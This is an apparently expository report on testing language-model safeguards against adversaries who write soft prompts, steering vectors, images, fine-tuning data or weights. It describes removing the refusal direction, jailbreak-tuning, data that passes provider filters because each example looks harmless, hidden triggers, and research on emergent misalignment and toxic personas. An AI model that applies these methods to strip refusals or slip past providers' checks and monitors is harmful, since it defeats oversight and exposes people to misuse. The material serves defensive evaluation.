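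Six soft vectors brought the networks to the best possible performance, as if they had seen far more evidence than six real flips can provide. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the ideal probability of heads on the next flip is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which is 12.5% after no heads in six flips and 25% after one. This prediction would keep shifting as further flips came in. Soft prompts could even make untrained networks predict well.

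But soft prompts could not adapt the trained networks to a mixture of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and one with 80%. The networks had learned to settle on a single bias as evidence came in, while the new task required them to track two possible biases. Changing the weights worked. Genewein and colleagues connect this with a finding by Petrov and colleagues that prefixes can bring out skills a model already has but cannot teach it new ones. This limit does little to protect refusals, because chat models often retain the ability to answer the requests they refuse, as erasing the refusal direction shows.

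The unsuccessful trials by Mishra and colleagues, which used up to 15 soft vectors, look less reassuring in this light. In the one sample they print, from Llama-3.2-1B, the best prefix had four vectors, and the reply began in the middle of a line of networking code. The prefix failed to copy the steered reply, but at least in this case it removed the refusal. The model refused the request without the prefix, and refused again when the researchers replaced each soft vector with the nearest real token.

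An evaluator should therefore judge a soft-prompt search by behaviour as well as by whether it matches a target text. Mishra and colleagues say their impossibility theorem does not cover soft vectors, so these trials are the only evidence they offer for this kind of access.

### The 2023 scaling law

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much text an attacker can dictate by changing vectors near the start of the input. Fort chose random target texts and used gradients to find a change to the first $a$ vectors that would make the model generate the target exactly, always taking the likeliest token. The longest target that worked half of the time followed

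$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one input vector controls. Changing only half of a vector's coordinates halved the result, as did requiring one change to work for two different inputs with two different targets.

| Model | Width | Output tokens per input vector ($\kappa$) | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36 | 22 |
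| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |

Fort explains the numbers by counting bits. A vector of width 512 with 16 bits per number holds $512 \times 16 = 8{,}192$ bits. The paper gives 2,048 because of an error in the exponent. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 provides about 15.6 bits. If every bit were equally useful, a free vector would be about 524 times as powerful as a token.

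In Pythia 70M, one vector controlled about 200 times as many output tokens as one ordinary token did. A single vector controlled 24 output tokens, while it took about eight ordinary tokens to force one. Per bit, however, tokens were 2.6 times as effective as vectors, which Fort attributes to the model's training on tokens. The token search was a simple greedy one, so a better search might lower the ratio of 200.

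The linear relation with the number of vectors is better supported than the relation with width. Pythia 2.8B is wider than Pythia 1.4B but had a lower $\kappa$, and Phi-1 had a third of the $\kappa$ of a Pythia model of the same width. All the models are small by the standards of late 2026, and none of the main ones is a chat model trained to refuse. An evaluator should measure $\kappa$ on the model being tested instead of calculating it from the width.

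Even so, the law helps to interpret the soft-prompt trials. Llama-3.2-1B has the same width as Phi-1, where a single vector could control 43 random tokens. If Llama is even roughly similar, 15 vectors should be able to control several hundred tokens, so the failure more likely came from a weak search than from a lack of capacity. Most attackers also don't need to control the exact text, since a compliant opening may be enough.

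Distance between the altered vector and the target offered limited protection. In Pythia 70M, the attack lost no strength with up to 100 unrelated tokens in between. With almost 2,000, one vector still controlled about eight tokens. A developer therefore cannot assume that placing safety instructions after untrusted vectors will cancel their effect.

### Writing activations at inner layers

An attacker who writes activations at an inner layer can, by definition, reach any state at that layer. The fixed-point proof also applies to the remaining layers, so an attacker who writes at every position of one layer can reach any final state. Fort took all the detailed measurements at the layer just after the embeddings, but reports that attacks on later layers worked equally well in exploratory tests.

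An attacker who can write activations, unlike one who can write only embeddings, can change several layers in the same pass, as when erasing the refusal direction, and can act on generated tokens without resubmitting the reply. The attacker can also intervene only briefly, because reasoning written under steering can keep its effect after the steering stops, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. An evaluator should therefore test steering on the first few tokens alone, as well as on the whole reply.

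Very large changes usually ruin the output, but the persona vector experiments and those by Shih and colleagues showed that the usable strength differs between models and tasks. Fort placed no limit on the size of the change. Soft prompts also tend to grow in norm during training. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues observed that the norm of a soft prompt for LLaMA 7B kept rising until the training loss levelled off.

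An evaluator can find the usable range of strengths by increasing the strength in steps and scoring each reply separately for harmful behaviour and coherence. The test should also include harmless requests, because a model that answers everything with fluent nonsense has not complied. The result should be a range of strengths for each layer and set of positions. If the service limits the size of vectors customers may submit, the evaluator should report whether the attack works within that limit.

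### Who can write vectors

Ordinary serving software gives few people this kind of access. Ko and colleagues say they built their plug-in because standard vLLM allows neither reading nor changing a model's internal states. Version 1, from November 2026, works with vLLM's normal serving command and keeps vLLM's main speed optimisations, so an operator can now leave steering on in a live service with only a slight slowdown in generation.

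Customers can use activation steering only if the operator lets their requests override the steering settings. An evaluator can check this by sending the same request with and without an override and comparing the replies. A service that accepts embeddings in place of text needs a similar check that also covers which positions the vectors can occupy and whether the server limits their length.

Some retrieval systems also let an adversary write vectors. Fort notes that these systems can encode a document and insert the resulting vectors directly, instead of giving the main model the document as tokens. Whoever controls the retrieval pipeline can then write vectors. Someone who only plants a document in the database has less control, because the encoder determines which vectors the document produces. Many systems insert retrieved documents as text, and in those, someone who plants a document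 has only text access.

Shared infrastructure could create write access by accident. If a fault let one customer alter another's KV cache entries, the attacker could in effect write a prefix into every layer. The formula with $\lambda$ would then apply to each layer separately, and the attacker could also change the content tokens' entries. This access is stronger than the cache leaks described earlier, which only reveal what someone typed. An intruder who controls the whole server can probably copy the weights too, so the evaluator should assume the intruder has them.

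### Images and audio

Many ordinary users can upload images, which give them far more choice than text that takes similar compute to process. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers of 8 bits each, or about 1.2 million bits. That is equivalent to about 77,000 tokens from Fort's vocabulary. One second of audio with 16,000 samples of 16 bits has 256,000 bits, equivalent to about 16,000 tokens.

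Being able to make small changes matters as much as the number of bits. Replacing one token can abruptly change the meaning of a sentence, whereas changing a pixel by one step out of 255 barely affects the picture. An attacker can therefore follow gradients on an image almost as if the input were continuous, and people may not notice the result.

The theorem about free vectors still does not apply to images. Suppose an encoder turns an image into 256 vectors of width 4,096, or 1,048,576 numbers. A smooth function of 150,528 pixel values cannot fill a space with about seven times as many dimensions, so no image can produce almost any of the possible combinations of vectors. Pixels also take only whole-number values, so the set of possible images is finite, like the set of prompts. An image is therefore as unlikely as text to match a steered state exactly, but it may come closer to that state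 than text does, or cause the same behaviour from a different state.

Attackers do not always need access to the target model to design such an image. Jiang and Haghtalab's survey of earlier attacks includes work that exploits the widespread use of two public image encoders, CLIP and BLIP. An attacker can optimise an image on the public encoder and send it to a closed model that uses the same one. Other attacks in the survey use a picture to show words that the service might have rejected as text. The two kinds need different defences, because resizing or compressing an image may destroy carefully adjusted pixels but will usually leave large printed words readable.

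With audio, the attacker's access depends largely on how the service processes the sound. If it transcribes speech and passes only the transcript to the model, the attacker has text access, plus any transcription errors they can cause. If the model receives vectors computed from the sound itself, the attacker has a wider channel, similar to the one images provide.

Robots can receive a new continuous input before every action. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that, for one common design of robot controller, almost any sequence of actions has a sequence of inputs that produces it. The attacker writes a new vector at each step, so the restriction on generated text does not apply. Jiang and Haghtalab suggest that a video played to the robot could serve as the input, but their proof assumes the attacker can choose any vectors, and a camera and its encoder would restrict that choice. The attacker must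 still know the desired output, but this is less of an obstacle with robots, because someone who wants a drone to hit an object may well know the path it has to take.

An evaluator can match the test to the interface as follows.

| Attacker | What they can write | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who uploads images or audio | Pixels or sound samples | Optimise files within the service's size and format limits, then submit them through the normal upload |
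| Customer of a server that accepts embeddings | Vectors at the permitted positions | Optimise vectors for single requests and for many requests at once, within any length limit |
| Customer who can override steering settings | The settings the operator exposes | Vary layers, vectors and strengths, and score behaviour and coherence separately |
| Person who controls a retrieval pipeline that inserts vectors | Vectors at the positions of retrieved documents | Optimise a soft prefix there, with short and long requests after it |
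| Operator of the server | Any activation | Apply the recorded intervention directly |

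## Testing an adversary who can fine-tune through a service

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples, and the provider trains a model on them. Training changes the model's weights, so the same prompt produces different internal states than it did before. An evaluator therefore has to consider every model the service would produce and every prompt the customer could send to each one.

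### One reachable set for each model

Let $\Theta_S$ contain every setting of the weights that service $S$ will produce from data it accepts. The reachable set is then a union of text-reachable sets:

$$R(\text{fine-tuning}, M) = \bigcup_{\theta \in \Theta_S} R(\text{text}, M_\theta)$$

The union includes the states of the original model, since the customer can choose not to train. It may also include states that no prompt can produce in the original model. The theorem by Mishra and colleagues does not rule this out, because it compares steered and natural states under the same set of weights.

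Training examples consist of tokens, so the union is still finite, but the customer has far more to choose from. By the earlier rough count, a full context of 131,072 tokens can specify about 68 arbitrary states of Llama-3.2-1B, while a training set of 10 million tokens contains enough bits to specify about 5,200. The customer can use only part of that capacity, because the training algorithm determines how the examples change the weights.

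Although a tuned model uses the same weights for every request, training can make its behaviour depend on the input. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes tuned models that look harmless in tests and show dangerous capabilities only when the input contains a trigger known to the attacker.

### What "the same state" means in two models

An evaluator can subtract a state of the original model from a state of the tuned one, but the difference is informative only if the coordinates mean the same thing in both. Rotating every vector in the residual stream and adjusting the matrices to match would change the states but not the replies, as with the final states that logits reveal, apart from complications with normalisation. Identical states can also produce different replies if the two models' later layers differ.

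Fine-tuning is unlikely to rotate the coordinates like this, because it starts from the original weights and usually changes them little. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier findings that tuned models stay close to the original weights and that some behavioural directions survive chat training. The comparison is easiest to interpret when training changes only the layers before the one the evaluator examines. The later layers are then identical in both models, so equal states at all positions guarantee equal next-token probabilities.

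| Comparison | Method | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Run both models on the same tokens and measure how far each state moves | Harmless training moves states too, so the test needs a model tuned on harmless data as a control |
| Projection | Measure how much of the movement lies along a known direction, such as refusal | The direction may no longer have the same effect in the tuned model |
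| Transplant | Copy the tuned model's states into the original model and let it continue | The tuned model's later layers may cause part of its behaviour |
| Behaviour | Send both models the same requests and score the replies | Equal scores can come from different states |

### Steering as an edit to the weights

Some steering vectors correspond exactly to a change in the weights. Suppose a layer's output matrix $W$ takes an input $z$ and adds $h = Wz + b$ to the residual stream, where $b$ is a constant vector called a bias. Adding a steering vector $v$ gives

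$$h + v = Wz + (b + v)$$

so adding $v$ to the activations at every position has the same effect as adding $v$ to the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this identity to treat steering as a special case of a weight update.

Removing a direction works similarly. For a vector $r$ of length one,

$$h - r r^{\top} h = (I - r r^{\top})Wz + (I - r r^{\top})b$$

so multiplying both the matrix and the bias by $I - rr^{\top}$ stops this component from writing along $r$. Arditi and colleagues apply the change to the embeddings and to the output matrices of every attention and MLP step. The residual stream is the sum of what these components write, so its component along $r$ is then zero everywhere. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert's matrix needs the same change, which *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) made in GPT-OSS-20B. That paper also notes that the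 two versions belong to different threat models, although their effects are identical. One requires access to the model while it runs, the other a lasting change to its weights.

The equivalence depends on the architecture. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn et al., 2025) explains that Gemma's MLP step normalises its output and rescales each coordinate before adding it to the residual stream. A direction missing from the matrix's output can reappear after the rescaling, so the simple formula is no longer exact. Gemma and Llama also have no output biases, so a fine-tuning run that only adjusts existing parameters has to produce any constant shift through other parameters.

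A low-rank update can do this approximately. LoRA leaves $W$ fixed and trains an update $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ equally few rows. For an input $z$, the update adds

$$\Delta W z = \sum_{k=1}^{\rho} b_k\,(a_k \cdot z)$$

where $\rho$ is the rank, $b_k$ is a column of $B$ and $a_k$ is a row of $A$. Each $b_k$ acts as a steering vector whose strength, $a_k \cdot z$, depends on the input. If typical inputs have an average $\mu$ that is not zero, choosing $b_1 = v$ and $a_1 = \mu / \lVert \mu \rVert^2$ gives an average strength of exactly one, though the strength still varies from input to input. A different $a_1$ could keep the strength near zero for most inputs and raise it for a few, which a constant vector cannot do.

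| Change in a model of width 4,096 | Numbers to choose | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector or bias | 4,096 | One fixed shift for every input |
| Rank-8 update of one square matrix | 65,536 | A mixture of eight directions, with strengths that depend on the input |
| Whole square matrix | 16,777,216 | Any linear function of the matrix's input |

Removing a direction $r$ from the output of a matrix $W$ changes the matrix by $-r(r^{\top}W)$. This change has rank one, so LoRA can represent it exactly for each output matrix. An adapter that leaves the embeddings unchanged cannot remove the component along $r$ that the embeddings contribute at the start.

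Input-dependent steering can also be reproduced exactly by editing the weights. *WAQS* (2026) describes a method that changes the activation by an affine function of itself (a matrix product plus a constant) and folds that change into the weights. Edits that only amplify a direction are more limited. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) points out that they multiply a component the activation already has, so they can't introduce one that is absent.

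Xu and colleagues compared how vectors, LoRA updates and updates to a whole matrix affect behaviour in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, multiplying each change by a range of strengths. All three gave similar curves. The model's preference for the target concept rose roughly linearly at low strengths and then levelled off. Its answers were most coherent and relevant near zero strength and became less so in both directions.

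These identities prove that suitable weights exist, but a customer who can only upload examples may not be able to get the service to produce them. An evaluator who has the weights can make the equivalent edit directly, then check whether training under the service's settings leads to similar behaviour.

### A prompt as a temporary weight update

Text can also have the same effect as a change in the weights, but only for one token at a time. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention step followed by an MLP. Let $a$ be the attention output for a token without some part of the prompt, and $a + \delta$ the output with it. If $W$ is the first matrix of the MLP, the update

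$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

gives $(W + \Delta W)a = Wa + W\delta = W(a + \delta)$. The MLP therefore computes the same result as if the missing text were there. The update has rank one, and of all the updates that match the MLP's input in this way, it is the smallest.

Goldwaser and colleagues extended the result to whole models with modern architectures and tested it on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. With the prompt folded into the weights, the models gave nearly the same logits and generated the same tokens as with the prompt. However, the method requires new weights for every token, and the basic formula was numerically unstable at low precision.

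Some fine-tuning attacks may have no equivalent prompt, because a prompt can supply only the values of $\delta$ that its tokens produce. A prompt's update also changes with each token, while fine-tuning must find one update that works for all of them. According to Genewein and colleagues, a prompt should be enough for an ideal predictor when the target is a single task that the training data already covered. Answering harmful requests may well meet that condition, so an evaluator who finds a successful fine-tuning attack on refusals has good reason to look for a prompt that does the same.

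### Directions that training moves along

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow topic can cause misaligned behaviour well beyond that topic, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the model then gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions unrelated to code, and in 6% on a broader set of 48 questions. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

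Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the corresponding change in GPT-4o's activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the original model, then used it to compare activations on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activation rose most and kept the ten with the strongest effect on behaviour. The strongest of these responds to what they call a toxic persona. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Steering with a vector and fine-tuning on a dataset can therefore affect behaviour through the same direction.

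The result extends to open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment training in four open models strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62%.

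Chen and colleagues used a different method, persona vectors, in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a written description of a trait and computes a difference of means, as for the refusal direction. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) credits the work with connecting shifts in activations to changes in behaviour caused by training. Computing a persona vector does not require a tuned model, so an evaluator could compute the vector before a customer trains the model, then check whether the training moves activations along it.

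Nadaf tested whether such directions are necessary for emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any misalignment training, he had the model read identical replies after system prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and used the differences in activations to find a small persona subspace. Projecting this subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned replies from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of replies. But removing it also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so the drop in misaligned replies may partly reflect the failure to learn that behaviour.

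Training can also leave a nearly constant shift in a model's activations that closely resembles a steering vector. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averaged the difference in activations between original and tuned models over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. Adding this average to a tuned model's activations made it write about the topic of its training data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke with advice on high-growth stocks. An AI agent that could see these differences identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as often as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the shift, so the absence of a shift does not show that the training was harmless.

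A single direction in the model's activations does not explain every case. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. After training with a rank-32 form of LoRA, 3.4% of the model's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after fine-tuning all the weights on the same data. On their main measure, the cosine between the shift in activations and the misalignment direction was 0.17 for a rank-1 update and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. With an independently built direction, the cosines were negative for all versions of the chat model, although full fine-tuning still had the lowest. Even a cosine of 0.17 means that the misalignment direction accounts for only about 3% of the shift's squared length.

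*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training pushes a model towards a darker persona and also damages its ability to play a range of distinct personas. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust emergent misalignment is. Its experiments produced misalignment from narrow data, but the results depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of that data, and similarities between LoRA updates did not reliably change when the behaviour did. A control dataset with the same format and length but harmless content would help separate these explanations.

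### Similar harm from different states

Fine-tuning attacks that make a model's replies equally harmful can change its activations in different ways. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with two attacks, each using ten examples. One attack used harmful requests with compliant answers. The other gave the model a new identity and trained it to begin each reply by introducing itself. Both attacks raised the average harmfulness of replies from close to 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

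A probe on the original model could separate harmful and harmless requests from about layer 14 onwards. After training on harmful answers, this separation dropped sharply beyond layer 19. After the identity attack, it remained almost unchanged, so the model apparently still represented these requests as harmful but complied anyway. Training on harmful answers also moved the model's internal states for harmful requests much further than those for harmless ones, whereas the identity attack moved both about equally.

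Leong and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the identity attack shifts states at right angles to the harmfulness direction. If training pushed every request equally far along that direction, the probe would still rank harmful requests above harmless ones, and both groups would still move equally far. An evaluator can tell the two kinds of shift apart by reporting each group's average projection as well as how well the probe separates the groups. A monitor that only checks whether the model recognises harmful requests could miss this attack.

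### What a service can limit

A provider can restrict $\Theta_S$ by screening the training data, limiting how training changes the weights, and testing the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. A customer under all these restrictions has much less freedom than an auditor who can choose any data and training objective.

Early attacks faced few obstacles. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes an experiment in which ten harmful examples and $0.20 of training through OpenAI's service were enough to override many of a model's safeguards. Providers then began to filter uploaded data, according to the survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024). Microsoft now checks training data on Azure automatically, rejects a job if harmful content exceeds a set severity, and tells the customer which categories of harmful content caused the rejection.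 After training, it tests the model for harmful replies before the customer can deploy it.

Filters work best when individual examples are harmful. If its errors were independent, a filter that catches half of such examples would let a set of ten through only about once in a thousand attempts. When each example looks harmless alone, the same filter may pass the whole set every time. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* warns of this kind of data. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, describe other attacks, including hidden behaviours and small amounts of harmful data mixed with benign examples. Their experiments use only harmful data for these attacks, because they study people who hold the weights. The success rates therefore do not show how often the attacks would pass a provider's filter.

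Caps on training steps would have to be very strict. The identity attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat took five steps, making five passes over ten examples in batches of ten, and fine-tuning can undo some attempts to remove dangerous knowledge within 16 steps. A minimum dataset size does not help either. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* gives a minimum of ten examples, the number each of these attacks used.

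Limiting the rank of weight updates is no better as a safeguard. Removing the refusal direction requires only a rank-one change to each matrix, and LoRA caused more emergent misalignment than full fine-tuning in the insecure-code experiment. Full fine-tuning is not reliably safer, though. Drake and Eberstadt found that training all the weights on bad medical advice made about 19% of replies misaligned.

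The choice of layers and training objective may matter more. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that unsafe personas spread more readily to other topics when training changes early layers than later ones. *Objective Matters* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics caused almost no drift towards undesirable personality traits under two objectives, one of which penalises departures from the original model's outputs. The training data was benign, so this result is better evidence about accidental harm than about attackers.

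Blocking a known bad direction during training can fail to reduce misalignment or even increase it. Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the weight updates instead of from the activations, and misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-32B away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, and misaligned replies rose from about 19% to 28%. One possible reason is that training adjusted the weights to compensate for the steering, and the adjustment remained after the steering stopped.

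Tests of the finished model can miss rare or conditional behaviour. If 3.4% of replies are misaligned, a test that samples 20 replies has an even chance of finding none. A secret trigger of three random tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 has about $2 \times 10^{15}$ possibilities, so a provider cannot find it by trying them all. Test results can also change between runs. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a dataset once passed OpenAI's tests but later failed with the same settings. A reply attributes the failure to a problem that OpenAI has since fixed.

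Providers can also retrain a model that has become misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used 200 benign examples to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* found that realignment at first seemed almost immediate. But after the researchers removed a difference between the datasets that was unrelated to their meaning, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Neither result shows that retraining would remove a behaviour an attacker had tied to a secret trigger.

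### Running the test

An evaluator can first attack a copy of the model using the service's training method, but without the service's filters or final tests. This shows what the permitted kind of training can do to the weights. The evaluator can then repeat the attack through the real service, using an ordinary customer account, to see how much protection those checks add. If the attack succeeds only without the checks, the model's safety depends on them, and the evaluator should repeat the attack through the service whenever the provider changes them.

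The record should include the base model, the number and type of examples, the training method, the number of steps, the rank, the cost, and the number of rejected jobs. It should also include results from several random seeds, because a single run may not be typical. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 tuned checkpoints to measure how much safety scores vary with the seed and sampling randomness.

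If the evaluator can see activations, they should record and compare those of the original model, the steered model, the attacked model and a model tuned on harmless data, using the same requests and replies for all four.

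## Testing an adversary who holds the weights

Someone who holds a model's weights has none of the limits of a fine-tuning service. They can change anything in the model, including a single activation on a single input. No provider screens their data, tests the result or logs their requests, and they can keep trying for as long as they can pay for computing. They also run the model without the filters that a company places around it.

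When a developer releases a model's weights, it permanently gives up the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards after someone finds a weakness, and withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Refusal training remains in the weights but is often easy to reverse. AISI did not need to reverse it in DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that occasionally refused a hacking task, because a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

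### Cost instead of reachability

With no limit on the budget, this adversary can reach every internal state. They could even replace all the weights with those of another model. Asking whether they can produce the recorded state therefore tells an evaluator nothing about the model. A more useful question is how much it costs them to get the behaviour they want:

$$C(M) = \min_a \{\, \mathrm{cost}(a) : H(a(M)) \geq h,\ \ U(a(M)) \geq (1-\delta)\,U(M) \,\}$$

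Here $a$ is an attack, $H$ measures harmful behaviour and $U$ measures general ability. The evaluator chooses $h$, the harmfulness score that counts as success, and $\delta$, the loss of ability an attacker would accept. Without the condition on $U$, an attack can count as successful even if it destroys most of the model's general ability. When Hossain and colleagues maximised harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 59% to 18%.

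The number of training steps is a poor measure of the resources an attack needs. The identity attack on Llama-2 used ten short examples per step, while other attacks process more than 30,000 tokens per step. An evaluator should also report the examples, tokens, computing time and money used, including those used in the failed runs that led to the successful one. Removing the refusal direction takes very little computing because it requires no training. Once someone uploads the edited weights, others only need to download them.

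The cost means little without a comparison, because the attacker has alternatives. They could train a similar model from scratch, or tamper with another open model $M'$ of similar ability. Releasing $M$ saves them

$$S(M) = \max\big(0,\ \min(C_{\text{scratch}},\, C(M')) - C(M)\big)$$

Suppose that removing the refusals costs $50 for $M$ and $60 for $M'$, and that training from scratch costs $10 million. Releasing $M$ then saves an attacker $10. If $M$ were a hundred times harder to tamper with, the attacker would just use $M'$ instead.

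### How well refusals survive tampering

Developers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals survive fine-tuning, but their own tests tend to overstate how well these defences work. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review led by Stephen Casper, which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best resisted only several hundred steps.

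TamperBench, a benchmark published by Hossain and colleagues in February 2026, applies the same nine attacks to every model. They tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had added defences. The attacks were six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, and one that alters internal representations while the model runs. For each model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 settings and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth of its original value. StrongREJECT rates from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a reply answers a harmful request.

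Every model reached at least 0.74 under some attack. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.84. The most damaging kind was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful requests combined with a jailbreak prompt. The attack on internal representations had comparatively little effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so an evaluator who tried only that attack would have judged those models much safer than they are.

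One of the defended models, ReFAT, is directly relevant to the refusal finding because its developers simulated the removal of refusal directions during training, so that the model would learn to refuse anyway. It still exceeded 0.74. Training a model to withstand the recorded intervention does not necessarily make the behaviour hard to elicit for someone who can fine-tune the model.

Another defence, TAR, lowered the worst score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12. But it reduced the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to 18% before any attack, partly because the model stopped following the answer format. Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

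Some defences did help against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful. With tuned settings, the Booster defence reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, scores were still at least 0.82 with the tuned defences. Booster may therefore help a fine-tuning service that can enforce such limits, but not a developer who publishes the weights.

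These scores have limits as evidence. Each is the highest of up to 360 runs, so random variation pushes it up a little, and Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before any tampering. The benchmark also measures how harmful a model becomes within a fixed search, not $C(M)$, the smallest budget that would have been enough. Larger models resisted tampering no better in two preliminary tests. Harmful LoRA training on 64 examples raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

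### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for the worst case

An attacker with a large budget can go beyond removing refusals and train the model to be better at harmful tasks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss-120b before the company released it. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but lacked the means to train an equivalent model from scratch.

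The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0% while maintaining its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained the model further on biology, with a web browser, and on hacking competitions, with a terminal. They compared it with three open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold.

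In biology, the training helped a great deal, partly because the model no longer refused. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and trailed it on the others. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. In hacking, the gains were within the margin of error. The model failed mostly because it managed its time poorly and used tools clumsily, and training on security problems did little to fix either.

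Repeated private attempts could compensate for some of this weakness. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. That many attempts would be feasible for someone searching a copy of some software on their own machine, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in either area. That conclusion depends on how good the simulated attackers were. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and their tools basic, and that they did not restore the documents OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. These limits may understate the risk from gpt-oss. The comparison with open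 models, however, probably overstates the gap between gpt-oss's worst case and theirs, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models for harm.

I think the larger problem is that the baseline moves. If each release is judged against the best open model so far, ten releases that each add three points will add thirty, and no single developer will have made a significant difference. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. Their comparison models date from mid-2025, so the reassuring result for gpt-oss is weak evidence about the open models of late 2026.

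### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place, so the attacker only has to stop the refusals. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to supply it. They can set the activations to any values, but they don't know which values would encode an answer that neither they nor the model has.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Its strong filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about these topics and about as well on unrelated questions. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times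 as much as models with the best post-training defences could withstand.

One of their controls, fine-tuning the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, gives evaluators a simple way to distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. Models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations associated with harmful topics, quickly regained the suppressed knowledge, while the filtered models did not improve. The knowledge must still have been in the circuit-broken models' weights, since the new text did not contain it.

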